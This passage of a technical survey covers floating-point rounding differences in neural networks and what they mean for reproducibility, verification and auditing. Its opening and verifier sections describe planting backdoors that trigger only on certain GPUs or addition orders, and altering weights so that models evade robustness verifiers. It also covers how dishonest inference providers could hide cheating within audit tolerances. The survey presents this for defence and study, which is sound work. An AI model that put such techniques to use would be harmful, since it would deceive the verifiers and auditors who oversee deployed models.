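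Higher precision is therefore not a sufficient defence, because an attacker who controls the weights can shrink the margin to match.

The attack worked more than half the time when it targeted up to four images in one model, but it was ineffective on larger sets. The researchers could also make a model fail on one device and behave correctly on all the others, with success rates between 64% and 99%.

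They then tested what a defender could do without knowing the target image:

| Defence | Backdoors that still worked |
|---|---|
| One step of fine-tuning on clean data | 0–6% |
| Three steps of fine-tuning | less than 1% |
| Running an fp32 model in mixed precision | about 10–25% |
| Changing the batch size | from almost none to almost all |
| Adding noise to the input | most, until the noise exceeded about 1,000 fp32 steps |

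Fine-tuning works well against the backdoor because it changes the weights, and the backdoor depends on a margin close to zero. Changing the batch size is unreliable because the changed rounding happens to preserve the backdoor on some GPUs and models.

The attacker must alter the model before the victim deploys it, for example by uploading a modified copy to a public model collection. The attacker must also know which GPUs the victim uses and get the chosen image into the production system. Someone with that much control could often install an ordinary backdoor, with a trigger in the image, instead. The hardware trigger is harder to investigate because an engineer who reruns the suspicious image on a development machine sees the correct label.

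Chen, Peng and colleagues showed in 2025 that attackers can also use a compiler's harmless transformations to introduce malicious behaviour, as Möller and colleagues note.

### What a robustness proof covers

A robustness verifier tries to prove that no small change to an input can change its label. Given an image $x$ and a distance $\varepsilon$, it has to cover every image $x'$ within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, and there are too many of these to test one by one.

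A complete verifier either proves the claim or finds a counterexample. MIPVerify, for example, turns the network into an optimization problem and looks for the smallest margin that any allowed image can have. If that margin is positive, the label cannot change.

An incomplete verifier is faster but sometimes gives no answer. One common type uses a Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how much the margin can change per unit of distance. The margin can then fall by at most $L\varepsilon$, so the label is safe if

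$$m(x) > L\varepsilon,$$

where $m(x)$ is the margin at the original image. With a margin of 0.50, $L = 1.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the margin can fall by at most 0.45, and the proof succeeds.

Most verifiers analyze the network in exact real arithmetic. If the smallest exact margin near an image is $10^{-7}$, the proof is valid for the exact network, but a deployed program with a rounding error of $10^{-6}$ may still assign a different label to an image the proof covers.

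*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) proves that such narrow cases always exist for a continuous network if the verifier's claim is true for one image and the network gives another image a different label. As the first image gradually changes into the second, the smallest margin in the surrounding region changes continuously from positive to negative. Just before it reaches zero, it is positive but smaller than any given rounding error.

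### Proofs that deployed programs contradict

Jia and Rinard tested this with MIPVerify and two small convolutional networks. They looked for images that a network misclassified even though the verifier had proved that no such image existed. For each network, they started with 32 test images and adjusted the brightness of each until the proof only just succeeded. They then ran the same weights with five convolution routines.

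| Convolution routine | Handwritten digits (of 32) | CIFAR-10 (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix product on a CPU | 2 | 16 |
| PyTorch's default on a CPU | 3 | 12 |
| Matrix product on a GPU | 1 | 7 |
| cuDNN's implicit matrix product | 3 | 6 |
| cuDNN's Winograd routine | 7 | 25 |

Altogether, they contradicted the verifier in 82 of 320 cases, including 32 with the Winograd routine, which has larger rounding errors. The verifier's own arithmetic may also have contributed, because its solver uses floating-point numbers.

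Proofs from incomplete verifiers are harder to contradict because the verifiers' estimates usually leave some margin for error. CROWN, one such verifier, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the brightness-adjusted ones. However, when Jia and Rinard chose the network and its weights as well as the input, they also found false proofs from CROWN for all five routines.

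Making $\varepsilon$ slightly smaller than the distance in the proof does not solve the problem, because the rounding error can exceed that difference. Jia and Rinard warn that an attacker could increase the error by choosing the weights.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows how much the risk of false certificates depends on who chose the weights. The study used a Lipschitz certifier that computes with exact fractions and has a machine-checked correctness proof, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network. For three ordinary fp32 image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only at distances of about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ to $2 \times 10^{-6}$. At the usual distances of 0.141 to 0.3, a search around every certified test image found none.

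Murray then altered the classifiers to greatly increase their rounding errors while barely changing the exact function. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. At the usual distances, the search now found counterexamples to 24 certificates for digits (0.25%), 204 for clothing (2.5%) and 370 for CIFAR-10 (7.9%). These are minimum numbers, since the search could have missed others. Rounding at these distances poses little risk to users who certify their own ordinary models, but a stranger's model could have been altered in this way.

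### Adding rounding errors to the proof

A verifier can avoid false proofs by including a limit on the rounding error. A Lipschitz constant alone cannot do this, because rounding can make the computed output jump by a fixed amount between two inputs that are extremely close together. Murray therefore keeps the constant for the exact network and adds separate limits for rounding. The label is safe if

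$$\hat m(x) - L\varepsilon - E_{\text{ctr}} - E_{\text{ball}} > 0.$$

Here $\hat m(x)$ is the margin the program computes for the original image. The exact margin for that image may be lower by up to $E_{\text{ctr}}$. Moving to another allowed image can reduce the exact margin by $L\varepsilon$, and the margin the program computes for the new image may be lower still, by up to $E_{\text{ball}}$.

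In the earlier example, the margin of 0.50 exceeds $L\varepsilon = 0.45$ by 0.05. If the two rounding limits are 0.01 and 0.02, the proof still succeeds. If each is 0.03, the proof fails, even if no allowed image would change the label.

To calculate the limits, Murray tracks the largest possible deviation from layer to layer, much as the recursion for two backends does. The calculation covers every image in the region and also checks that no number can overflow.

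The method rejected every false certificate that Murray had found. For the altered models, it issued no certificates at the usual distances, which is safe but not very useful. The table shows the share of test inputs that it could certify for ordinary fp32 models. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in fp64 and used the measurements to tighten the limits.

| Task | Ignoring rounding | With rounding limits | With tighter limits |
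|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| Particle physics data | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Characters, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| Characters, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The loss is small except for CIFAR-10. The 62-class character model has the same architecture as the CIFAR-10 model but lost only about one percentage point, so network size does not explain the difference. The rounding limits grow with the size of the input, and the CIFAR-10 images are large relative to the distance $\varepsilon$. On average, the rounding limits used up 8% as much of the margin as $L\varepsilon$ did for the character model, and 109% as much for CIFAR-10.

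For the physics task, widening the layers from 128 to 1,024 neurons also raised the loss from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points, although the tighter limits recovered about four fifths of it.

The older tool ERAN can also account for rounding, but its limits on rounding error grow much faster. With a setting that deliberately undercounted its fp32 rounding errors, ERAN kept 99.6% of its correct certified predictions for digits but only 1.3% to 70% for the other four image tasks. Murray's method kept at least 98.3% on four of the five tasks and 76.6% on CIFAR-10. Neither tool certified any predictions in fp16. The first layer of the CIFAR-10 model has $n = 3072$, and fp16 has $u = 2^{-11}$, so $nu$ is 1.5, which makes worst-case limits of this kind useless.

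### When the order of operations is unknown

A bound on rounding error is valid only for the programs it covers. Interval arithmetic, for example, computes a lower and an upper bound at each step and rounds both outward. The interval always contains the exact result, but it may not contain the result of a program that performs the same operations in a different order.

For example, adding $2^{24}$, $-2^{24}$ and 1 from left to right in fp32 gives 1, and interval arithmetic gives $[1, 1]$. If the deployed kernel adds $2^{24}$, 1 and $-2^{24}$ instead, it returns 0, which is outside the interval.

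An attacker can exploit numerical differences between the verifier's environment and the deployed one. Murray notes that other researchers have planted backdoors that respond to the order of addition or the precision of the arithmetic. A network with such a backdoor can behave well when verified and badly when deployed. The researchers misled every verifier they tested.

Murray's limits hold for any order of adding the products, so a user does not need to know the order, but the limits are wider as a result. For the three-term sum, a limit of this kind allows an error of about 6, which covers both 0 and 1 but is too wide to be much use for a result of that size.

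The user still needs to know the precision plan and the algorithm. Murray's theory assumes that each operation rounds to the nearest number in the deployed format. It does not cover matrix units that drop bits, kernels that convert fp32 inputs to TF32, or Winograd's method, which does more than reorder the same sum. Murray leaves fused operators and hardware-specific kernels to future work. The tests covered only fully connected ReLU networks with layers of at most 1,024 neurons. The machine-checked proof covers the mathematics but not the Python program that applies it.

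Another approach is to verify the program code itself, including its order of operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tested eight general software verifiers on 912 tasks involving neural network code. In its basic configuration, ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, but it ran out of time or memory on the other 750 tasks. CBMC gave 371 correct answers but reported 121 violations that did not exist. Supplying it with code for mathematical functions such as the exponential reduced these false reports to between 25 and 69. Another tool, PeSCo, reported 10 to 27 faulty programs as correct. A correct proof applies only to the code the tool examined, and a GPU library may use different code.

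Jia and Rinard recommend that verifiers state which implementations their proofs cover. They also suggest using coarse number grids to make the deployed program match the proof. If every exact result is a multiple of some spacing, and the rounding error is always less than half that spacing, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result.

### Checking a computation done elsewhere

A client who pays a company to run a large model may want to check that the company has not substituted a smaller or more heavily compressed one. The simplest check is to run the same input elsewhere and see whether the outputs match bit for bit, but an honest company can fail this check if the two runs use different GPUs.

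Yao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *TAO*, propose a protocol that accepts a small error in each operator. It works as follows:

1. The model's owner publishes cryptographic hashes of the weights and the graph of operators, along with the tolerances. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes.
2. The provider runs the model and publishes hashes of the input and output. If nobody objects within a set time, the result stands.
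3. A challenger reruns the model. If the outputs differ by more than the tolerance, the provider divides the graph into parts and commits to the values that pass between them.
4. The challenger picks the first part whose output is outside its tolerance. They divide that part again, and continue until only one operator is left.
5. A referee checks that operator, using inputs that both sides accept.

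With 4,096 operators split in two each round, this takes 12 rounds. The tests on models with roughly 1,000 to 5,000 operators took 11 to 13 rounds. Checking one operator at a time also avoids multiplying worst-case errors through the whole network.

The referee can use either a mathematical rounding bound, like those for dot products, or a tolerance based on measurements. To set the measured tolerance, Yao and colleagues ran 50 inputs per model on four types of GPU, recorded how far each operator's results differed, and multiplied the largest differences by three. This tolerance limits the whole distribution of errors, so a provider cannot give every element an error that would be normal only for the worst element.

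To test the tolerances, the researchers simulated a dishonest provider who changes the intermediate results to get a different label or next token. The table shows how often these changes succeeded without exceeding the tolerance, across five groups of targets.

| Tolerance | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound | 14.6–58.6% | 0% | 6.4–12.6% |
| Probabilistic bound | 0% | 0% | 0.6–2.4% |
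| Measured tolerance | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For the two language models, the measured tolerances were typically 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the theoretical ones. They caused no false disputes in 1,000 honest runs. These results do not rule out a stronger attack or a rare false dispute.

TAO's measured tolerance is tighter than its mathematical bound, but enforcing it requires more trust. The referee can reject a result whose error exceeds the bound without relying on anyone's opinion. If the error is within the bound but above the measured tolerance, a committee reruns the operator and votes, which works only if most members are honest.

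Without a dispute, the required settings slowed Qwen3-8B by only 0.3%. A dispute required the challenger to do between 0.39 and 1.24 times as much computation as one run of the model. Most results would go unchecked, so the protocol relies on penalties. If a provider saves one dollar by cheating and the chance of detection is 5%, the penalty must be more than 20 dollars, assuming that honest providers are never penalized.

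The protocol also needs someone with access to the weights and enough hardware to rerun the model. New chips or libraries may need new measurements. The tests used fp32 with TF32 switched off, while language models usually run in bf16. Differences between honest runs would be larger in bf16, so the tolerances would presumably have to be wider, leaving more room for cheating.

Choices between nearly tied tokens remain difficult. Yao and colleagues suggest agreeing on a tie-breaking rule in advance, such as always taking the token that comes first in a fixed order. But a rule for near-ties needs a cutoff, and rounding can put two honest machines on different sides of it. If the cutoff is 0.01 and the machines calculate margins of 0.0099 and 0.0101, only the first machine applies the rule.

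### Replaying a training run

An auditor can check a developer's account of how it trained a model by repeating part of the training. The auditor loads saved weights, trains on the recorded data in the recorded order, and compares the resulting weights with the next saved ones.

If the auditor's GPU rounds differently from the developer's, the weights will not match even when the developer is honest. Each update can carry the difference into the next. The auditor therefore has to accept some deviation, and a dishonest developer could use that allowance to hide a small change to the data or the training method. Rounding differences have more time to grow when the developer saves weights less often, so the auditor needs either a wider tolerance or more frequent saves.

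Some researchers avoid the tolerance by recording how the original run rounded, as Yao and colleagues describe. The developer computes in higher precision than the final format and logs rounding decisions. Suppose the two GPUs get 1.00390 and 1.00391, the earlier pair of values on either side of a bf16 rounding boundary. If the developer rounded down and logged it, the auditor rounds down too, and both continue with 1.0. This allows an exact replay on a different GPU, but it makes training slower and more complicated.

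TAO could also handle training disputes by first finding the earliest step where the two sides disagree and then the disputed operator within that step. Yao and colleagues describe this extension, but their experiments cover only inference.

### Identifying the system from its outputs

The same differences that complicate an audit can reveal which system produced an output. According to Möller and colleagues, researchers have used small differences in model outputs to identify CPU designs, software stacks and GPU architectures. A client could use these differences to check whether a provider runs the hardware it advertises. They could also help an attacker find out which GPU a target has, which the attacker needs to know for a hardware-triggered backdoor.

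If a service returns detailed scores, their last digits may be enough, but rounding them to a few decimal places can hide small differences. If the service returns only labels, the client needs boundary samples, which researchers originally designed to identify processors.

Matching outputs cannot prove which machine a provider used, since different hardware can return the same bits. Autotuning can also make one GPU return several outputs for the same input, so a mismatch does not prove that the hardware differs. A reliable test would therefore need several inputs and repeated sessions.

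### Compressed files that another machine cannot decode

Learned data compression fails more abruptly than classification when two machines round differently. The sender and the receiver run the same network to estimate the probability of each possible next symbol. The sender gives likely symbols shorter codes, and the receiver needs the same probabilities to read the codes.

The sender and receiver typically convert the probabilities into tables of whole numbers. Suppose one symbol's share is 19,660.498 on the sender's machine and 19,660.502 on the receiver's, which are adjacent or nearly adjacent values in fp32. They round to 19,660 and 19,661, so from then on the receiver interprets the compressed data on a slightly different scale. The error grows as it decodes more symbols, until it gets one wrong. If the network uses earlier symbols to predict later ones, its next probabilities are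 also wrong, and the rest of the file can become unreadable.

In 2019, Ballé and colleagues addressed this problem by computing the probabilities with integer networks, whose sums are exact and do not depend on the order of addition.

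## Making implementations agree, and what it costs

Integer networks like those of Ballé and colleagues give identical results on different machines, but most models run in floating point. Developers of those models must either fix the order of addition and the places where kernels round, or accept small differences and limit their effects. Closer agreement usually means giving up more of the optimizations that make inference fast.

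Structural differences are worth removing first, because matching the arithmetic does not affect them and removing them may not slow the model down. Numbering only the real tokens stopped padding from changing the labels that GPT-2 classifiers assigned. It also let the software pad each batch to its longest text instead of to a fixed width. In tests by Kasa and colleagues, this left about a quarter as many padded tokens to process and made inference 2.0 to 2.5 times as fast.

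### Deterministic settings

PyTorch and TensorFlow have settings that avoid algorithms whose results can vary between runs. PyTorch's setting uses a deterministic kernel where one exists and otherwise raises an error if the operator is known to be nondeterministic. Yuan and colleagues warn that results can still vary in practice with such settings on.

The settings matter more for training than for generating text, where the usual kernels already give the same result on every run. For example, a widely used Triton version of the attention gradient avoids atomic adds by recomputing some values, which takes 40% more arithmetic, according to Thinking Machines. *DASH* (Qiang, 2026) schedules the work of a deterministic attention kernel more efficiently and raises gradient throughput by up to 1.28 times.

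Deterministic training can also rule out fused kernels. AMD lists a configuration that switches off several of them and uses a plain form of attention, which stores a score for every pair of tokens. For one text of 4,096 tokens and 32 attention heads, these scores take

$$32 \times 4096^2 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 1 \text{ GiB}$$

per layer in a 16-bit format. At 32,768 tokens they take 64 GiB. AMD also has a test that compares the list of switches with the source code, so a newly added fusion fails the test until a developer has reviewed it.

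All of this gives agreement only on one machine with one software version, and the result can still change with the batch size.

### One reduction order for every batch size

A batch-invariant kernel adds up the terms for each input in the same order, however many other inputs share the batch. Operators that treat every number separately, such as ReLU, are normally batch-invariant already. The operators in a language model that normally aren't are normalization, matrix multiplication and attention. Thinking Machines published a batch-invariant design for each in 2025.

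For RMSNorm, one core computes the whole sum for a row. If there are more rows than cores, each core works through several rows in turn. If there are fewer, some cores stay idle. The kernel leaves them idle instead of splitting rows across cores, because a small batch takes little time anyway.

The simplest solution for matrix multiplication is to compile one configuration, with one tile size and one tensor-core instruction, and use it for every batch size without splitting the sums. This is least efficient for very small batches, where the tiles are too large and there are too few of them to keep every core busy.

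Attention is harder because its sums run over the earlier tokens, and the server may process those tokens all at once or in several pieces. The software writes new keys and values into the cache before attention starts, so that the kernel always reads them in the same layout. Long texts also need split sums, because otherwise a single new token gives the GPU too little work. An ordinary kernel sets the number of splits according to the load, so it might divide 1,000 cached tokens into four stretches of 250 or two of 500. The batch-invariant kernel instead fixes the size of a stretch. With a size of 256, it always divides 1,000 tokens into three stretches of 256 and one of 232.

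### What batch invariance costs

Thinking Machines measured a performance loss of about 20% for matrix multiplication compared with cuBLAS. To test a whole server, they generated 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each with an eight-billion-parameter model on one GPU. This took 26 seconds with ordinary vLLM, 55 with the first deterministic version, and 42 after they improved the attention kernel. They had done little to optimize these kernels.

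Soon afterwards, the developers of the inference engine SGLang reduced the slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives an average of 34.35%, compared with 61.5% for the 42-second version.

*LLM-42* contains less favourable measurements. On one layer, run on an H100, the matrix kernel from Thinking Machines reached at most 194 trillion operations per second, against 527 trillion for cuBLAS. That is a loss of 63% rather than 20%, so the slowdown evidently depends heavily on the hardware and the matrix shape. In whole-server tests, SGLang's deterministic mode had 24 to 36% lower throughput, so the same work took 32 to 56% longer.

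Response times increased more when the server was busier. At 12 requests per second, the median rose from 2.15 to 4.64 seconds. At 18 requests per second, it rose from 2.84 to 10.6 seconds, presumably because the slower server was closer to its capacity and requests had to queue.

For text classifiers, Kasa and colleagues found that batch-invariant kernels caused almost no slowdown at a batch size of one, but latency was 1.3 to 1.5 times the usual for large batches. The results were bitwise identical across batch sizes for all 64 test texts. However, the logits differed from those of the ordinary kernels by up to 0.219, and two of the 64 labels changed in bf16. A team that switches to batch-invariant kernels therefore has to test the switch like any other change of backend.

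### Support in vLLM and SGLang

By late 2026, both engines offered batch invariance as an option. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as beta and warns that it may reduce performance. The feature previously required an NVIDIA GPU of the H100 generation or newer, but now works on NVIDIA GPUs from the A100 generation onwards and on some AMD and Intel hardware. The developers have tested it on models from more than a dozen families, including DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3 and Qwen3.

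On recent NVIDIA GPUs, the current version of vLLM can also choose the tile size of some matrix products according to the batch, instead of relying on one size for every batch as it did before. This need not break batch invariance, because changing the tile size can change the speed without changing the order of addition, as the autotuning experiments by Cooper and colleagues showed.

SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar mode that works with several attention backends. In this mode, the FlashInfer backend cannot reuse stored results when prompts begin with the same text, so a server that relies on such reuse may have to switch backends.

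SGLang can also reproduce randomly sampled answers. It uses a seed to compute a noise value for each candidate token, adds that value to the token's logit, and picks the token with the highest total. Answers still vary between seeds, but a given seed produces the same answer whenever the logits are identical.

Setting the option does not guarantee agreement on every model and GPU. In *Batch-invariance*, Yang, In and Zhang (2025) tested vLLM's initial code and found that none of the small models they tried was batch-invariant on their machines. They did not test the model for which the developers had reported success, and the code has changed a great deal since. Users can check their own setup with little effort by running the same prompts alone and in batches of different sizes, then comparing the logits bit by bit.

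### The same result on one GPU or eight

Batch-invariant kernels can still give different results when the number of GPUs changes. Zhang, Ding and colleagues traced this to the layers where each GPU computes part of every sum (*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, 2025). Putting different layers on different GPUs does not change the arithmetic, and giving each GPU a full copy of the model changes only the batch size.

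Suppose that a sum consists of eight blocks, $t_1$ to $t_8$. An ordinary kernel on one GPU adds them from left to right. On two GPUs, one adds $t_1$ to $t_4$, the other adds $t_5$ to $t_8$, and the system then combines the two totals. The grouping has changed, so the rounding may too. The new method, called TBIK, always uses the tree

$$\big[(t_1+t_2)+(t_3+t_4)\big]+\big[(t_5+t_6)+(t_7+t_8)\big].$$

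The order of the additions is the same on one, two or four GPUs. One GPU can perform all seven. With two, each computes one square bracket, and the final addition combines their results. With four, each computes one pair.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues tested this with 12 combinations of GPU count (one, two, four and eight) and batch size (8, 16 and 32). Across these combinations, Qwen3-8B produced an average of 12 different texts per AIME'24 problem in ordinary bf16, 7.87 with batch-invariant kernels, and one when TBIK was added.

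The middle figure is close to the expected maximum of eight texts across the four GPU settings. With one or two GPUs, the batch size no longer mattered, so each setting gave one text. With four or eight GPUs, it still mattered, and each setting gave up to three. The batch size doesn't matter with two GPUs because combining their partial sums takes only one addition, and $a+b$ equals $b+a$ even in floating point. With more GPUs, the common ring method can add the partial sums in a different order for different positions in the batch, as *LLM-42* explains.

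vLLM's current batch-invariant mode addresses the second problem by adding the GPUs' totals in a fixed order. This works only if the size of the data is a multiple of 16 bytes, as it is for every model on vLLM's list. It does not make two GPUs agree with four, however, because each GPU's total covers a different part of the sum.

On four NVIDIA H20 GPUs, the full set of kernels made responses 22 to 63% slower than ordinary bf16. Batch invariance accounted for 10 to 33 percentage points of the slowdown, and the tree for another 5 to 30. The tree kernel must store several partial sums at once, and it ran at only 63% of the speed of cuBLAS in bf16. The same kernels can run in the trainer, so a sampler on four GPUs and a trainer that does not split its sums can agree exactly during reinforcement learning.

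### The same result on different GPU generations

A fixed tree does not guarantee identical results across GPU generations, because their tensor cores round differently. The ReproFuse kernels by Cooper and colleagues avoid tensor cores. They read bf16 weights from memory, widen them to fp32 inside the processor, and multiply and add with the standard fused multiply-add instruction, which must return the same bits on every compliant chip.

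The kernels must also perform these instructions in the same order on every GPU, so ReproFuse does not use autotuning. It splits long sums according to their length alone, not the number of cores, and combines the parts in a fixed order. For batches of up to 64 rows, the batch size does not affect the order either.

Cooper and colleagues measured the cost of these rules one at a time:

- Avoiding tensor cores made matrix products 2.4 times slower than TF32 for small batches and 5.6 times slower for long prompts.
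- Using fixed configurations instead of the fastest one cost 1.4% at the median and 21.9% at worst, for the matrix shapes in the models they tested.
- Keeping the order independent of the batch cost 5 to 25% for batches of up to 16 on the A100 and H100, and 2 to 9% for batches of 32.

Splitting the sums and combining the parts in a fixed order was still 1.9 to 5.6 times as fast as not splitting them for most small-batch products.

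Three models then generated answers on an A100, an L40S and an H100. In ordinary bf16, the generated text differed between at least two of the GPUs for 31 to 100% of the problems in each test. With ReproFuse, the text was identical in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test. In the twelfth, the text differed for one problem (0.08%), but the final answer was the same.

That one difference came from attention. ReproFuse covers only the linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic. In the first layer, the H100's attention kernel returned values that differed by about $6 \times 10^{-8}$, which changed a token at one exact tie. Complete agreement would also require a fixed-order attention kernel. The tests covered only NVIDIA GPUs, and Cooper and colleagues describe agreement between manufacturers as an open problem.

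ReproFuse was 1.17 to 1.43 times as fast as LayerCast, an earlier fp32 method, on the A100 and H100, and 1.6 to 3.1 times as fast on the L40S. These figures do not compare either method with ordinary bf16, which can use tensor cores. The relative speed of GPUs also changes without tensor cores. The L40S has a higher peak speed than the H100 for ordinary fp32 arithmetic, and it ran four of five layers of a small language model faster than the H100 did.

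### More precision instead of exact agreement

Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast makes disagreements rare without fixing the order of addition. The simplest way to do this is to run the whole model in fp32, but that takes about twice the memory and time of bf16. LayerCast instead stores the weights of the linear layers in bf16 and converts them to fp32 one layer at a time, just before each matrix product. This takes 34% less memory than full fp32. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged across different batch sizes and numbers of GPUs.

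The saving is mostly in storage rather than speed. The matrix kernel still reads the temporary fp32 copy, so as much weight data passes through memory as with full fp32, and reading the weights often limits how fast a model generates text. ReproFuse is faster partly because it avoids the temporary copy.

Cooper and colleagues also measured why extra precision works so well without being exact. They compared the margin at each token with the amount by which the margin changed between GPUs. For small values of $x$, the share of tokens with a margin below $x$ was roughly $\rho x$, where $\rho$ was between 0.06 and 0.17. If the margin changes by $\Delta$, a token then has a chance of about

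$$q \approx \tfrac12\,\rho\,|\Delta|$$

of changing. The factor of one half is there because only a change in one direction reverses the order of the two tokens.

With $\rho = 0.1$ and the median change for each method, this gives:

| Method | Median change in the margin | Chance per token | Chance over 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bf16 | 0.063 | 0.3% | 96% |
| LayerCast, A100 and L40S | 0.000018 | 0.00009% | 0.09% |

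Ten times more precision makes a changed token about ten times less likely, but the chance never reaches zero. LayerCast left differences in five of the 12 combinations of model and test, affecting at most 0.51% of problems. Only 2 to 4% of the margins were bitwise identical between GPUs, so almost all the agreement came from margins wide enough to outweigh the numerical differences. Such margins offer little protection against an attacker, who can create near-ties even in fp32.

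### Recomputing only some of the results

Batch-invariant modes usually slow down every request in a batch, even if only one user needs a repeatable answer. In a test from *LLM-42*, a server handling 11 ordinary requests generated 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 required determinism, SGLang had to use its slower kernels for all of them, and the rate fell to 415.

LLM-42 instead generates tokens with the ordinary kernels and checks only the requests that need it:

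1. The server processes the prompt without mixing it arbitrarily with other prompts, so the starting point is always the same.
2. It generates a fixed number of tokens, such as 32, in ordinary batches.
3. It runs these tokens through the model again in a single pass that always has the same shape. Most kernels use one reduction order for a given shape, so this pass gives the same result every time.
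4. If the tokens match, the server sends them to the user. Otherwise it keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, takes the next token from the checking pass, and discards the rest.
5. It replaces the cached keys and values with those from the checking pass and continues.

The last step is necessary even when all the tokens match, because otherwise rounding errors from the ordinary batch would stay in the cache and could change a later token.

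Checking longer windows of tokens uses the GPU more efficiently, but a mismatch then wastes more work. The server generated 6.8% more tokens than it returned when each window held 32 tokens, and 46.4% more when each held 256. LLM-42 therefore checks short windows from several requests together, for example eight windows of 32 tokens.

In the test with 11 requests, this kept the rate at 911 tokens per second, about 2% below normal. Even when every request needed determinism, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight workloads and 6% slower in the other. The guarantee holds for one type of GPU. Users receive tokens in groups after each check, instead of one by one.

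A classifier makes only one decision per text, so it can use a simpler check based on the margin condition. Kasa and colleagues ran a classifier in bf16 with a batch size of 32, then used fp32 and a batch size of one to recompute the predictions with the smallest margins.

In the researchers' main results, recomputing 7.1% of predictions would have caught 95.2% of the 375 labels that changed, and recomputing 13.8% would have caught them all. But they chose the cutoffs for recomputing using the same predictions they tested them on. When they set the cutoff on 547 texts and tested it on 1,274 others, it required recomputing 22.45% of the predictions and caught all 44 changed labels. Few labels changed among the first 547 texts, so the right cutoff remains uncertain.

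For a rule that acts when a probability exceeds 0.8, the researchers instead recomputed only the predictions closest to 0.8. These were 4% of the cases, but they left out three of the 21 cases in which the action changed.

### Integers and written accuracy limits

Integer addition gives the same total in any order as long as no sum overflows. The product of two signed 8-bit integers is at most 16,384 in size, so a sum of 4,096 such products is at most about 67 million, which fits easily in a 32-bit accumulator that can hold about 2.1 billion. Any kernel that adds these products without dropping bits therefore gets the same total on any chip.

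Implementations also have to convert values to integers in the same way, which requires a scale fixed in advance. Kasa and colleagues confirmed this for a BERT classifier on two Android phones. When the scale was calculated from the batch, the other texts in the batch changed a text's probabilities, though not its label. Integer models also often keep softmax and normalization in floating point, where implementations can still differ. Converting a model to integers changes its outputs, so a developer has to check that accuracy is still acceptable.

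For systems where a fault could injure people, a written limit on the error may be more useful than matching another machine's output. The general ONNX standard does not specify how operators are computed, so it cannot be used to decide whether a particular rounding error is acceptable. ONNX has a working group on a profile for safety-related systems, SONNX, which aims to define operators more precisely.

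If every implementation must compute each logit to within $\varepsilon$ of the exact value, two implementations can differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ in each logit. The margin condition then guarantees that they choose the same label whenever the margin in one of them is greater than $4\varepsilon$. With a limit of 0.001, for example, a margin above 0.004 is enough. The implementations can still use different kernels, but agreement is not guaranteed for inputs with smaller margins.

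Setting such a limit is much easier for a single operator than for a whole network, where worst-case bounds grow quickly with depth. The limit also has to depend on the input and the precision plan, for the same reasons that one tolerance doesn't suit every kernel test.

### The remedies compared

The table shows what each remedy keeps the same. The overheads come from different models, machines and baselines, so they cannot be used to rank the remedies.

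| Remedy | What agrees | What can still cause differences | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic settings | Repeated runs on one machine | Batch size, GPU type, software version | 40% more arithmetic in one attention-gradient kernel |
| Batch-invariant kernels | Any batch size on one setup | Number and type of GPUs, software version | About 34–62% more time in the first 2025 versions |
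| TBIK | Any batch size, on 1, 2, 4 or 8 GPUs | GPU type, software version | 22–63% more time than bf16 |
| ReproFuse | Linear layers on three GPU generations, up to 64 rows | Attention and other operators | 1.17–3.1 times as fast as LayerCast |
| LayerCast | Almost all texts, but not the exact logits | Rare near-ties | 34% less memory than full fp32 |
| LLM-42 | Selected requests at any batch size | GPU type, software version | 2% lower throughput with 1 of 11 requests selected |
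| Margin check | Most labels, and all 44 at risk in one test | Scores and other decision rules | 22% of predictions recomputed |
| Integers with a fixed scale | Integer sums in any order | Operators still in floating point | A changed model, which needs its own accuracy test |

Kasa and colleagues prove that speed, accuracy and agreement can conflict if every fast and stable implementation has to discard information that accurate predictions need. They found no classifier that met this condition. In their tests, the remedies sometimes slowed computation but did not force a choice between accuracy and agreement.

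### When exact agreement is worth the cost

Exact agreement is worth the drawbacks when a mismatch itself causes a failure, as in learned data compression or an audit that compares outputs bit by bit. Developers also need it to reproduce a particular output, for instance to debug a crash, test a new software version, or explain a decision in finance or medicine.

Users rarely need every kind of agreement at once. A regression test that always runs on the same type of GPU needs only batch invariance. A company that may have to replay an answer years later on newer hardware needs either agreement across GPU generations or the old machines and software. If only a few requests need to be repeatable, selective checking is likely to slow the server less than making every request repeatable.

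For benchmark scores, error bars are usually more useful. Suppose a model solves each of 30 problems in 70% of the texts that rounding could lead it to write. A single greedy run then has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{30}} \approx 8.4 \text{ percentage points.}$$

Deterministic kernels would return the same score every time, but that score could still be 8 points too high or too low as an estimate of the model's ability. Averaging 16 independent samples per problem would reduce the standard deviation to 2.1 points. Yuan and colleagues recommend reporting error bars and the average answer length, and doing more runs for small tests and 16-bit formats.

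Error bars from one engine do not show the effect of another engine's defaults, so researchers should also report the software stack, as Pape and colleagues recommend, along with the number of GPUs and the batch size. Anyone who gets a different score can then look for the cause.

### Repeatable answers can be wrong

One objection to this effort is that determinism makes an answer repeatable but doesn't ensure that it is correct. A faulty kernel can be deterministic. If a model is wrong about a question in half of the texts it might write, fixing the order of addition only determines whether the user sees a right or a wrong answer.

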